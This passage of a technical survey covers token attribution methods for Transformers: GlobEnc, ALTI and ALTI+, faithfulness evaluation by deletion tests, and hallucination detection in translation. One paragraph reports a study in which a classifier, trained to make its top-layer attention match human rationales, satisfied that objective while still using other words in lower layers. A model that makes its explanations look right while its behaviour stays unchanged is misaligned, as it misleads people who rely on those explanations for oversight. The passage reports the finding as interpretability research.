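Ferrando and colleagues' method for dividing single predictions grew out of their work on encoders such as BERT, which read one text and have no target prefix. In 2022, two groups published methods for encoders, GlobEnc and ALTI. Both methods start from Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition of the attention block and use rollout to extend it from one layer to all layers.

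A score within one layer refers to vectors that already mix several input tokens, so the scores must be combined across layers to trace those vectors back to the input. GlobEnc and ALTI both use rollout in the same way to do this, but they compute the scores within a layer differently.

### GlobEnc: vector lengths after both normalizations

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, kept vector lengths as the measure and carried it to the end of the encoder layer. After the attention block come the feed-forward network, a second residual connection and a second layer normalization. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attention block's output for token $i$, the layer computes

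$$u_i = \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i) + \tilde{x}_i, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \mathrm{LN}_2(u_i)$$

GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward network's output, which does not split into one vector per token, and follows only the residual connection. With $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}$ for the part of $\tilde{x}_i$ that comes from token $j$, the token's contribution to the layer is approximately

$$e_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} - m(\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma_2$$

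and its score is the length of this vector. Here $\gamma_2$ holds the learned factors of the second normalization. The feed-forward network still has a small indirect effect, because $s(u_i)$ is the standard deviation of the complete vector. But this number is the same for every token $j$, so it can't change their order within the layer. The paper's title refers to the whole encoder layer, yet the method skips a network that holds about two thirds of the layer's matrix entries.

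Rollout no longer needs to add an identity matrix, since these scores already include the residual connections.

To test the result, Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT-base on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), inference between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They compared each method's scores for the classification token with a version of input × gradient that multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average rank correlations, with rollout applied to every method:

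| Scores within each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual connection counted as half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector norms, residual connection counted as half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector norms with the first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
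| The same, plus the first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is the original attention rollout. The third row keeps the attention weights but replaces the assumed half-and-half mix with a ratio computed from GlobEnc's scores, which raises the SST-2 correlation from −0.24 to 0.19. For norms, measuring the residual connection's share instead of assuming a half also raises the correlation, from 0.48 to 0.73.

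Rollout also helps. On SST-2, GlobEnc's scores from the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.77 after rollout through all 12 layers. The correlation had already reached 0.74 by the sixth layer. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in its first few layers and only adjusts their order afterwards, though they add that the predicted class may still change in the later layers.

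The methods ranked similarly on two other encoders. GlobEnc's correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 for BERT-large and from 0.47 to 0.68 for ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words.

### Why one normalization is worse than none

The SST-2 correlation drops from 0.73 to −0.21 in the table row with only the first layer normalization, even though that row includes more of the computation than the row above it.

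Rollout could have caused this by multiplying small errors, so Modarressi and colleagues also checked single layers. For 256 SST-2 sentences, they again multiplied gradients by inputs, this time to measure how much each of a layer's output vectors depends on each of its input vectors. The scores that included only the first normalization again matched the gradient-based scores much less closely, so rollout was not the cause. The gradient computation took about two hours, compared with five seconds for all the other methods together.

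The learned factors may explain this. In each normalization, a few factors are outliers, at least three standard deviations from the mean. Across BERT's layers, the outliers of the two normalizations are strongly negatively correlated, so one normalization tends to reduce the entries that the other enlarges.

For example, leaving aside the means and standard deviations, suppose one token adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 1). If the first normalization multiplies the two dimensions by 1 and 6, the vectors become (3, 0) and (0, 6), and the second token now looks twice as important. If the second normalization then multiplies the dimensions by 1 and 1/6, the vectors return to (3, 0) and (0, 1), so an analysis that stops between the two normalizations overstates the second token's importance.

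Modarressi and colleagues only speculate about this, and they did not test it by changing the factors. It fits the small difference (0.04 on SST-2) between GlobEnc and the version with no normalization. It also casts doubt on rankings of tokens by the attention block alone, including the full version of Kobayashi and colleagues' norms.

All these correlations use gradients as the standard, but gradients are one of the methods whose accuracy is disputed. A high correlation shows that GlobEnc approximates gradients well. A method that described the model more accurately than gradients do would have a lower correlation and so score worse on this test.

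### ALTI: distance from the output

ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, replaces the length of a token's vector with its distance from the attention block's output. As before, let $T_i(x_j)$ be everything that token $j$ adds to the output $y_i$ after the first layer normalization. Ferrando and colleagues measure the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors, and turn it into a share:

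$$d_{i,j} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k})}$$

A vector close to the output gets a high score, while one whose distance from the output is at least the output's own length gets zero. The shares for each position sum to 1.

This distance addresses Ferrando and colleagues' two objections to norms because it depends on a vector's direction as well as its length, and it does not square the very large entries in BERT's few outlier dimensions.

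An example shows how much the choice can matter. Three tokens add the vectors (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is their sum, (1, 1), whose absolute entries add up to 2:

| Vector | Euclidean length | Distance from (1, 1) | 2 minus distance | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0% |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 5 | −3 | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The third vector has the smallest norm, but ALTI assigns it the entire contribution. Removing the first vector would change the output from (1, 1) to (−3, 1), whereas removing the third would only change it to (1, 0). A vector's norm equals the distance the sum moves when only that vector is removed, so norms are the better guide to single removals within a layer.

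The first vector gets no credit because its first entry overshoots the output's, even though the two have the same sign. Before the cutoff, ALTI's score is a sum over entries, so each entry can be examined separately. Where the output is 1, a token that adds 0.5 scores 0.5, and one that adds 1 scores 1. Adding more lowers the score, so a token that adds 2 scores 0, and one that adds 4 scores −2. A token that adds −3 scores −3. ALTI therefore treats a large contribution that other tokens partly cancel much like a contribution in the wrong direction.

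If no token overshoots or opposes the output in any entry, the score is the sum of the token's absolute entries. If the only vectors were (4, 0) and (−3, 0), both would score zero and the shares would be undefined. Undefined shares are probably rare in BERT, because the vector a token keeps through the residual connection usually makes up most of the output.

ALTI omits more of the layer than GlobEnc does, because it stops at the attention block and leaves out the second normalization. Neither method includes the classifier on top of BERT, so each gives the tokens in a film review the same scores whether we ask why the model called the review negative or why it didn't call it positive. Ferrando and colleagues list this as a limitation compared with gradients, which differ by class.

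### Results of the deletion tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by comprehensiveness, which involves removing the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, which involves keeping only those tokens. They used the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four datasets: SST-2, IMDB, Yelp business reviews, and Wikipedia sentences in which the model must decide whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

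For BERT, each cell of the table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then sufficiency (lower is better):

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Input × gradient | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
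| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

As printed, the formula for comprehensiveness adds up four falls in probability and divides by six, so the highest possible score is about 0.67 rather than 1. On SST-2, ALTI's score of 0.317 corresponds to an average fall in probability of about 0.48, and rollout's 0.074 to about 0.11.

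ALTI had the highest comprehensiveness for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. It also had the best sufficiency in each, except for BERT on Yelp, where it tied with a version of integrated gradients. GlobEnc always beat attention rollout but usually did worse than integrated gradients.

The version of input × gradient that GlobEnc's evaluation used as its standard scores well below ALTI. If the deletion tests are right, that standard was not good enough to identify the best method.

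ALTI's comprehensiveness for BERT on Yelp is uncertain, because the paper's main table gives 0.255 and a later table gives 0.221 for what should be the same experiment. ALTI leads clearly with either value, since GlobEnc comes next at 0.118, but the discrepancy affects the size of ALTI's average lead. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI's comprehensiveness is 58% better than that of integrated gradients on average, which matches the average over BERT's four datasets with the higher Yelp value. With the lower value, that average would be 51%. The average over all 12 combinations is 39%.

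They also suggest that ALTI's advantage is largest for long texts. The BERT results only partly support this, because ALTI's lead over integrated gradients is 0.094 on both SST-2, which has short sentences, and IMDB, which has long reviews. Most of the evidence for a larger advantage on long texts comes from Yelp.

### Which change made the difference

Two of the ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, separate the effect of direction from that of outlier dimensions. In one, Ferrando and colleagues applied rollout to Kobayashi and colleagues' norms. In the other, they kept ALTI's distance but measured it with the Euclidean norm. The comprehensiveness scores were:

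| Scores within each layer | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, SST-2 | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.168 | 0.133 |
| Euclidean distance from the output | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.230 | 0.203 |
| Manhattan distance from the output (ALTI) | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.269 | 0.266 |

For BERT on SST-2, switching from length to distance accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. Using Manhattan instead of Euclidean distance matters more for RoBERTa than for BERT, and accounts for almost half of RoBERTa's improvement on IMDB. For BERT on verb number, however, Euclidean distance did slightly better than Manhattan distance (0.374 versus 0.372).

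The first row includes only the first layer normalization, the combination that did badly in the GlobEnc experiments, where its correlation with gradients was −0.21. Adding the second normalization, as GlobEnc does, raised that correlation to 0.77. It also improved the deletion results, but only modestly, with comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 rising from 0.134 to 0.174.

Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalization to ALTI made a negligible difference on SST-2 across ten versions of BERT. Neither group explains why lengths are so much more sensitive to this step than distances.

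It is also unclear why ALTI does so well in deletion tests, since in the three-vector example it ignores the vector whose removal matters most. One possible reason is that these tests remove up to half of the tokens at once, so vectors that cancel each other may disappear together. Another is that removing a word changes every layer's attention weights and normalization, which is different from subtracting one vector from one sum.

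### Ten versions of the same model

Ferrando and colleagues also compared explanations across ten BERT models trained on SST-2 that differed only in their random starting values. They argue that a good method should give the same explanation for two models that behave identically.

For each pair of models, they took each model's top 25% of tokens and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, if each list has two of a text's eight tokens and the lists share one, the similarity is 1/3. ALTI's top tokens overlapped more between models than those of the gradient methods, and its complete rankings had higher correlations.

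This tests consistency, which a method can have without being faithful. For example, scoring every word by its number of letters would give identical explanations for all ten models. Models that agree on nearly every label may also rely on different words, in which case faithful explanations should differ. The result is more useful alongside the deletion tests, because together they make it less likely that ALTI's lead depends on one lucky training run.

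### Scores that a model can be trained to change

An experiment on training with explanations provides separate evidence for tracing the whole encoder. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2 while also training its top-layer attention to focus on words that people had marked as reasons for the label. They then measured how well several methods' scores agreed with the marked words, out of a maximum of 100.

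Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for top-layer attention, but only from 59.0 to 64.5 for ALTI, and it stayed at about 58 for a version of DecompX, a later decomposition method. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to satisfy the training objective in its top layer while still using other words in the lower layers.

They also forced the classifier's attention rollout, which covers all layers, to match the marked words. Agreement then rose from 27.9 to 89.1 for rollout and from 59.0 to 87.9 for ALTI. This time the classifier itself seems to have changed, since its F1 score on the development set fell from 92.95 to 90.78. Attention in one layer can therefore be made to look right without changing the model's behaviour much, but this is harder with scores that cover the whole encoder.

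### Shortened texts as unfamiliar inputs

The main evidence that ALTI is more faithful than its rivals comes from deletion tests, so it depends on how well those tests measure faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues chose two deletion metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because Chan and colleagues had found in 2022 that both have high diagnosticity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes diagnosticity as how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. The unfaithful explanations in Chan and colleagues' comparison were random, so metrics that did well there may still be unable to rank two good explanations.

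The most common objection is that deleting words creates texts unlike any in the model's training data. If a review is reduced to *film not and the*, the classifier's confidence may drop either because an important word is missing or because the text is gibberish.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found this version of the objection too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a given trained model, they point out, removing the words clearly caused the fall in confidence. Their own objection is that a model's output for unfamiliar text depends on things it never learned from data, such as its random starting values, whereas people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned.

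They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, we replace it with the mask token, which never appeared in the training data for this task. Suppose the model gives *good* a probability of 0.95 for positive and *bad* a probability of 0.95 for negative, and happens to give the mask 0.9 for positive. Replacing *good* then lowers the probability of its class by only 0.05, while replacing *bad* lowers it by 0.85. With different starting values, the mask might get 0.1 for positive, and *good* would become the important word, even though the model treats real words the same way in both cases.

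Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but with most of its tokens removed at random, so the model is trained on shortened texts as well as full ones. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 points over six datasets, and the models' predictions were much more robust to missing tokens.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of changing the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Ferrando and colleagues' main tests used ordinary fine-tuned classifiers, so their deletion results would not count under this definition.

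That standard may be too strict for someone who wants to explain an existing model. Counterfactual training changes the model's parameters, so an explanation that is faithful to the new model may not be faithful to the old one. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead leaves the model unchanged and alters the input in ways that keep it close to ordinary text.

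The objection weakens ALTI's results but does not overturn them. All the methods were tested on the same models, and all of them produced unfamiliar texts. The difference between 0.317 and 0.223 would be an artefact only if removing ALTI's chosen tokens confused BERT for reasons unrelated to their role in the original prediction. Nobody has ruled this out, but it would have to happen for three models and four datasets. It also would not explain ALTI's low sufficiency scores, which show that its top tokens are enough to keep the prediction when most of the text is gone.

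### Missing comparisons and shifting scales

Ferrando and colleagues' table of results has no random baseline, so readers can't tell whether rollout's 0.074 is better than chance. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) shows why such a baseline matters. When classifiers handled texts from a different source than their training data, comprehensiveness and sufficiency often went up, and random scores sometimes beat several attribution methods. The paper recommends using a method on such texts only if it beats random scores.

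Ferrando and colleagues also didn't compare ALTI with any methods that work by changing the input, such as LIME. They cite *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) for the finding that deletion tests favour these methods, which use the model's outputs on the same kind of unfamiliar text.

The extreme version of this approach searches directly for the tokens with the best score. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same computing budget and compared them with a random search, which tries many random selections of tokens and keeps the best. Only their own, more systematic search consistently beat the random one, and it improved on the second-best method by up to 17 points in comprehensiveness. A method can therefore do very well on these metrics without using the model's internals. ALTI's scores are still informative, because ALTI doesn't use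 the metric to choose its tokens.

Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between methods. ALTI's comprehensiveness on SST-2 is 0.332 for DistilBERT and 0.269 for RoBERTa, which might suggest that it explains DistilBERT more faithfully. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with two simple models that this doesn't follow:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

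When all inputs are 1, both outputs are 1, and the coefficients are perfectly faithful attributions. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, averaging 0.90. The second model scores better only because it depends mostly on one input.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest score that any token ranking could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding those values exactly requires trying every token order, so they use an approximate search for longer texts. They found 11 studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models without correcting them.

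The result also depends on what replaces a removed token. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 images. It filled the removed areas with noise, a constant value, blurred surroundings or other replacements, and the ranking changed considerably with the choice. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that faithfulness metrics for images also disagree with one another, and that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method, can outscore leading methods.

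Researchers have fewer options for removing part of a text than part of an image, but they still have to choose between deleting a token, masking it and setting its embedding to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes deletion as one of several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness. Another is to check whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. That check can't be applied to ALTI, because its scores add up to 1 whatever the output is.

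### Partial deletion and fixed attention

Deleting tokens only partially might avoid some of these problems. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed masking random parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's score, so that few tokens disappear completely. This method also uses the sizes of the scores, not only their order.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in a later version of this idea, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 1.4 tokens on average and the second keeps 2.2, so the second is likely to look better at preserving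 the prediction.

They fix this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes the average number of kept tokens the same for every method. In the example, taking the square root of the first method's scores turns them into the second's, so the difference disappears. They applied the corrected metrics to the text-generating models Llama and Mistral, and no method was consistently best at sufficiency.

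Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the test. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights for the changed input, as it does in an ordinary deletion test. With fixed routing, it keeps the attention weights from the original text, so only the content of the removed tokens changes.

GlobEnc and ALTI both decompose a single run of the model and treat its attention weights and standard deviations as fixed. Their scores describe how the tokens' vectors combined in that run, which is closer to what a test with fixed routing measures. Ferrando and colleagues' deletion tests let the attention weights change. If a token matters mainly because it shifts attention towards other tokens, both methods would give it a low score because its own vector adds little to any layer, but deleting it can change the prediction a great deal.

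## 2022–2023: ALTI+ attributes each translated word to source and target tokens

ALTI multiplies together one matrix of shares from each layer, which works in an encoder because each layer takes its input only from the layer below. In a translation model, decoder layers also take input from the encoder. Later in 2022, Ferrando and colleagues adapted ALTI to this structure as ALTI+. For every word of a translation, ALTI+ gives each source token and each token of the target prefix a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1.

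### From one decoder layer to the whole model

ALTI+ first scores the prefix tokens in the decoder's self-attention block. As ALTI does in an encoder, it scores each token by how close the token's vector is to the block's output.

The next step does the same for the cross-attention block. Let $e_j$ be the encoder's final vector for source token $j$, and let $\tilde{y}^s_t$ be the output of the self-attention block, which the residual connection carries forward. The cross-attention block then produces

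$$\tilde{y}_t = \sum_j T^c_t(e_j) + T^c_t(\tilde{y}^s_t) + \epsilon$$

Here $T^c_t$ is what each vector adds after the block's linear maps and layer normalization, and $\epsilon$ contains the constant offsets. ALTI+ scores the residual's vector as well as the source tokens' vectors, and the resulting shares sum to 1 across all of them, unlike cross-attention weights, which sum to 1 over the source tokens alone.

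The residual's share belongs to the target prefix as a whole, so ALTI+ divides it among the prefix tokens in proportion to their self-attention shares. If the residual's share is 0.6 and two prefix tokens have self-attention shares of 0.2 and 0.8, they receive 0.12 and 0.48.

The last step connects the layers. Write $C^{\mathrm{enc}}$ for ALTI's matrix for the complete encoder. For decoder layer $l$, let $S^l$ hold the shares of the encoder's vectors and $P^l$ the shares of the prefix positions. The source tokens' scores are

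$$R^1 = S^1 C^{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad R^l = P^l R^{l-1} + S^l C^{\mathrm{enc}}$$

and the prefix tokens' scores are the product $P^L P^{L-1} \cdots P^1$. The formula for $R^l$ has two terms because source information can arrive through the layer's own cross-attention or through prefix positions that received it in a lower layer.

Suppose a model with two decoder layers translates *Guten Morgen* and is about to produce *morning*. The prefix has two tokens, a marker that starts every translation and the word *Good*. (We leave out the source's end-of-sentence token.) Let the encoder matrix be

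$$C^{\mathrm{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the encoder's vector for *Morgen* comes 30% from *Guten* and 70% from *Morgen*. Let the decoder's shares after the third step be:

| Layer and position | Encoder vector, *Guten* | Encoder vector, *Morgen* | Start marker's position | *Good*'s position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, start marker | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
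| Layer 1, *Good* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Layer 2, *Good* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the two encoder columns by $C^{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives the shares that the source tokens contribute directly in each row: 0.43 and 0.17 in the first, 0.17 and 0.23 in the second, and 0.20 and 0.30 in the third. The final scores for *morning* are then:

- *Guten*: 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.43 + 0.35 × 0.17 = 0.324
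- *Morgen*: 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.35 × 0.23 = 0.406
- start marker: 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.12 = 0.102
- *Good*: 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.168

The contributions add up to 1, and the source accounts for 73%. In the top layer alone, the source and the prefix positions each contribute half. The prefix tokens end up with only 27% because the vectors at their positions already contain source information from the first layer.

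This effect grows with depth. If the residual's share were 0.8 at every position in every layer, the prefix would keep 64% (0.8²) after two layers and 26% (0.8⁶) after six. Source contributions are therefore hard to compare between models of different depths.

ALTI+ counts the start marker as part of the target prefix, so even the first word can depend partly on the target side. In the LRP analysis by Voita and colleagues, by contrast, the source contribution at the first step is 100% by definition.

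### Feed-forward layers, output words and signs

ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks and the layer normalization that follows them, as ALTI does in the encoder. The shares therefore don't reflect whether these networks strengthen or erase a token's contribution.

Like ALTI, ALTI+ stops before the output layer, so after *She* it gives *has* and *read* the same attribution. A low score for a wrong word therefore belongs to the decoding step, and the right word would have received the same score there.

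Finally, the shares are never negative, even for a source word that makes the prediction less likely. They also always add up to 1, so they don't show how confident the prediction was.

### Alignment in the fifth layer

Ferrando and colleagues compared the cross-attention shares with human alignments on the 508 German-English sentence pairs from earlier studies. They used the fifth of six decoder layers, because previous work had found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn alignment. The table gives the mean AER of five training runs and the standard deviation:

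| Score within the layer | AER |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Vector norms with residual connection and layer normalization | 42.5 ± 0.8 |
| ALTI+ shares | 38.8 ± 1.3 |

Norm-based attribution did not improve when it included more of the attention block. ALTI+ decomposes the same block as the method in the third row, so its 3.7-point advantage over that method comes from measuring distance instead of vector length.

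The first two values match Kobayashi and colleagues' results for the output step, which is the relevant step for attribution. At the input step, norms had already given an AER of 25.0, so 38.8 is far above the lowest error rate obtained from attention layers.

Even at the output step, most of the improvement over attention weights may come from giving little weight to the tokens that end the sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already reached 39.3, within one standard deviation of 38.8, just by ignoring attention to the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark. Ferrando and colleagues point out that ALTI+ assigns almost nothing to the end-of-sentence token. It does this without being told which tokens to exclude, but the distance measure may not add much beyond that.

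The alignment test also uses only the source tokens' shares in a single layer, so it does not check how ALTI+ divides contributions between source and prefix or multiplies them across layers. Ferrando and colleagues did not repeat the deletion tests that had supported ALTI on classifiers for translation models.

### Token identity in the encoder

Ferrando and colleagues measured how much of each final encoder vector comes from the input token at the same position, because people who interpret cross-attention usually assume that the vector for *Buch* represents *Buch*. Across 1,000 German-English sentences, the average was 41% in their bilingual model. It was over 47% in M2M, a multilingual model that translates between 100 languages, even though M2M's encoder has 12 layers and the bilingual model's has six.

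So more than half of the vector that a decoder reads at the position of *Buch* comes from other words. This is why ALTI+ multiplies the decoder's shares by the encoder matrix. In the example above, the decoder's top layer gives the vector at *Guten* a share of 0.1, but the word *Guten* receives 0.2 after this multiplication.

For an encoder-only model, Brunner and colleagues had found a much lower average, around 10%, but they could still identify the input token from its final vector 93% of the time. So a token can be easy to recognize even when it makes up a small part of the vector. We can't tell from either percentage alone how much the decoder uses that token's meaning.

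### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà had suggested that attention to the end-of-sentence token lets information from the target prefix through, but most of their tests concerned a single sentence. ALTI+ allowed a broader test because it directly measures the residual's share in cross-attention. The attention weight on the end-of-sentence token correlated strongly with that share in almost every decoder layer, especially the last ones.

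Because the token's value vectors are nearly zero, some correlation follows from the arithmetic alone. The result confirms that the mechanism operates in ordinary translations, but does not show that the model learned to attend to this token for that purpose.

The shares within the prefix also show dependencies that cross-attention cannot represent. In a Spanish-English example from M2M, *for* depended on *thanks*, *Williams* on *Mr.* and *into* on *introducing*. M2M also takes a language tag, whose share was nearly constant except at proper nouns and at the word *hobby*. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model does not need the tag for words that occur in several languages.

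### Induced hallucinations and low-resource languages

If a hallucinated translation is largely unrelated to the source, its source contribution should be low. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues made the bilingual model hallucinate by inserting a token for unknown words into the target prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score fell from above 20 to below 3 after the insertion. In these cases, ALTI+ attributed little of the translation to the source.

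The two thresholds identify translations that collapsed, whatever the reason. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) used a similar rule with perturbed source sentences in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, and note that it does not specifically test for detachment from the source. Here the perturbation was applied to the prefix instead, so a shift towards the prefix is not surprising.

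M2M showed a similar drop in source contribution without any perturbation. Ferrando and colleagues compared English paired with French and Spanish, for which training data is plentiful, and with Zulu and Xhosa, for which fewer than a million sentence pairs exist. The source contribution was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa, but not in the opposite direction. They suspect that an unfamiliar language in the prefix affects the model much like a perturbation, so the model relies less on the source.

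Another possible cause is that Zulu and Xhosa have long words, which a tokenizer is likely to split into many pieces. The later pieces of a word depend on the earlier ones in any language, which would lower the average source contribution even in good translations. Separating the two explanations would require comparing only the first pieces of words.

Hallucination rates fit the first explanation. Guerreiro and colleagues studied M2M in more than 100 translation directions and found that it hallucinates mostly when translating between low-resource language pairs and out of English, with rates well above 10% in some directions.

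Researchers also applied ALTI+ to offensive words that have no counterpart in the source. In two examples from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on the multilingual model NLLB-200, the word *idiots* had a source contribution of 0.35 in a translation from Wolof, and *ass* had 0.20 in one from Quechua. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) extended the analysis to 164 languages. In 84% of the languages with toxic translations, the median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations. The two groups' scores can still overlap widely, so this result does not show that the score can identify individual toxic translations.

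### Natural hallucinations in German-English

Hallucinations are rare unless deliberately induced, so it is difficult to collect enough for a test. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins released a suitable dataset in 2022. They took 1.8 million translations by a German-English Transformer, selected suspicious ones with ten different methods, and had professionals label 3,415 of them. The dataset contains 323 hallucinations, 1,044 less severe errors and 2,048 correct translations.

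Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used these labels to test ALTI+ as a detector. They chose it over LRP because it takes less computation. For each translation, they averaged the source contribution over all target tokens and treated a low average as a warning. They compared it with four kinds of detector:

- Sequence log-probability, the translation model's own average confidence in its words, which had been the best detector until then.
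- COMET-QE, a separate model that predicts translation quality.
- LASER and LaBSE, which turn the source and the translation into vectors and compare them.
- XNLI, which estimates whether each of the two sentences implies the other.

The table gives two scores, each out of 100. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, so guessing would give 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are real hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

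| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached only | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |

For translations completely detached from the source, ALTI+ was about as good as the best external models and had more than twice the precision of log-probability. For all hallucinations together, it was barely useful at this threshold. To catch 90% of them, it had to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, with a precision of 12.5%. Flagging every translation would give a precision of 9.5%, the share of hallucinations in the dataset.

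Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. Suppose a translation has three hallucinated tokens with a source contribution of 0.3 each and seven other tokens with 0.7 each. The average is 0.58, much closer to a good translation's 0.7 than to the 0.3 of a complete hallucination. Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* that detectors based on source contribution also struggle with repetitive hallucinations, which quality-estimation models recognize easily.

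Dale and colleagues also used the score to replace bad translations. They let the model produce ten alternatives with dropout switched on, which makes its outputs vary, and kept the one with the highest source contribution. Three annotators then judged the results for 200 source sentences:

| Translation kept | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 20% |
| Highest ALTI+ source contribution | 22% | 49% |
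| Highest COMET-QE score | 22% | 54% |
| Highest LaBSE score | 16% | 56% |

ALTI+ removed as many hallucinations as COMET-QE without needing a second model. LaBSE did significantly better than ALTI+ on both measures. The annotators did not see alternatives picked at random, so some of the improvement may come from translating a difficult sentence again.

### Eighteen translation directions

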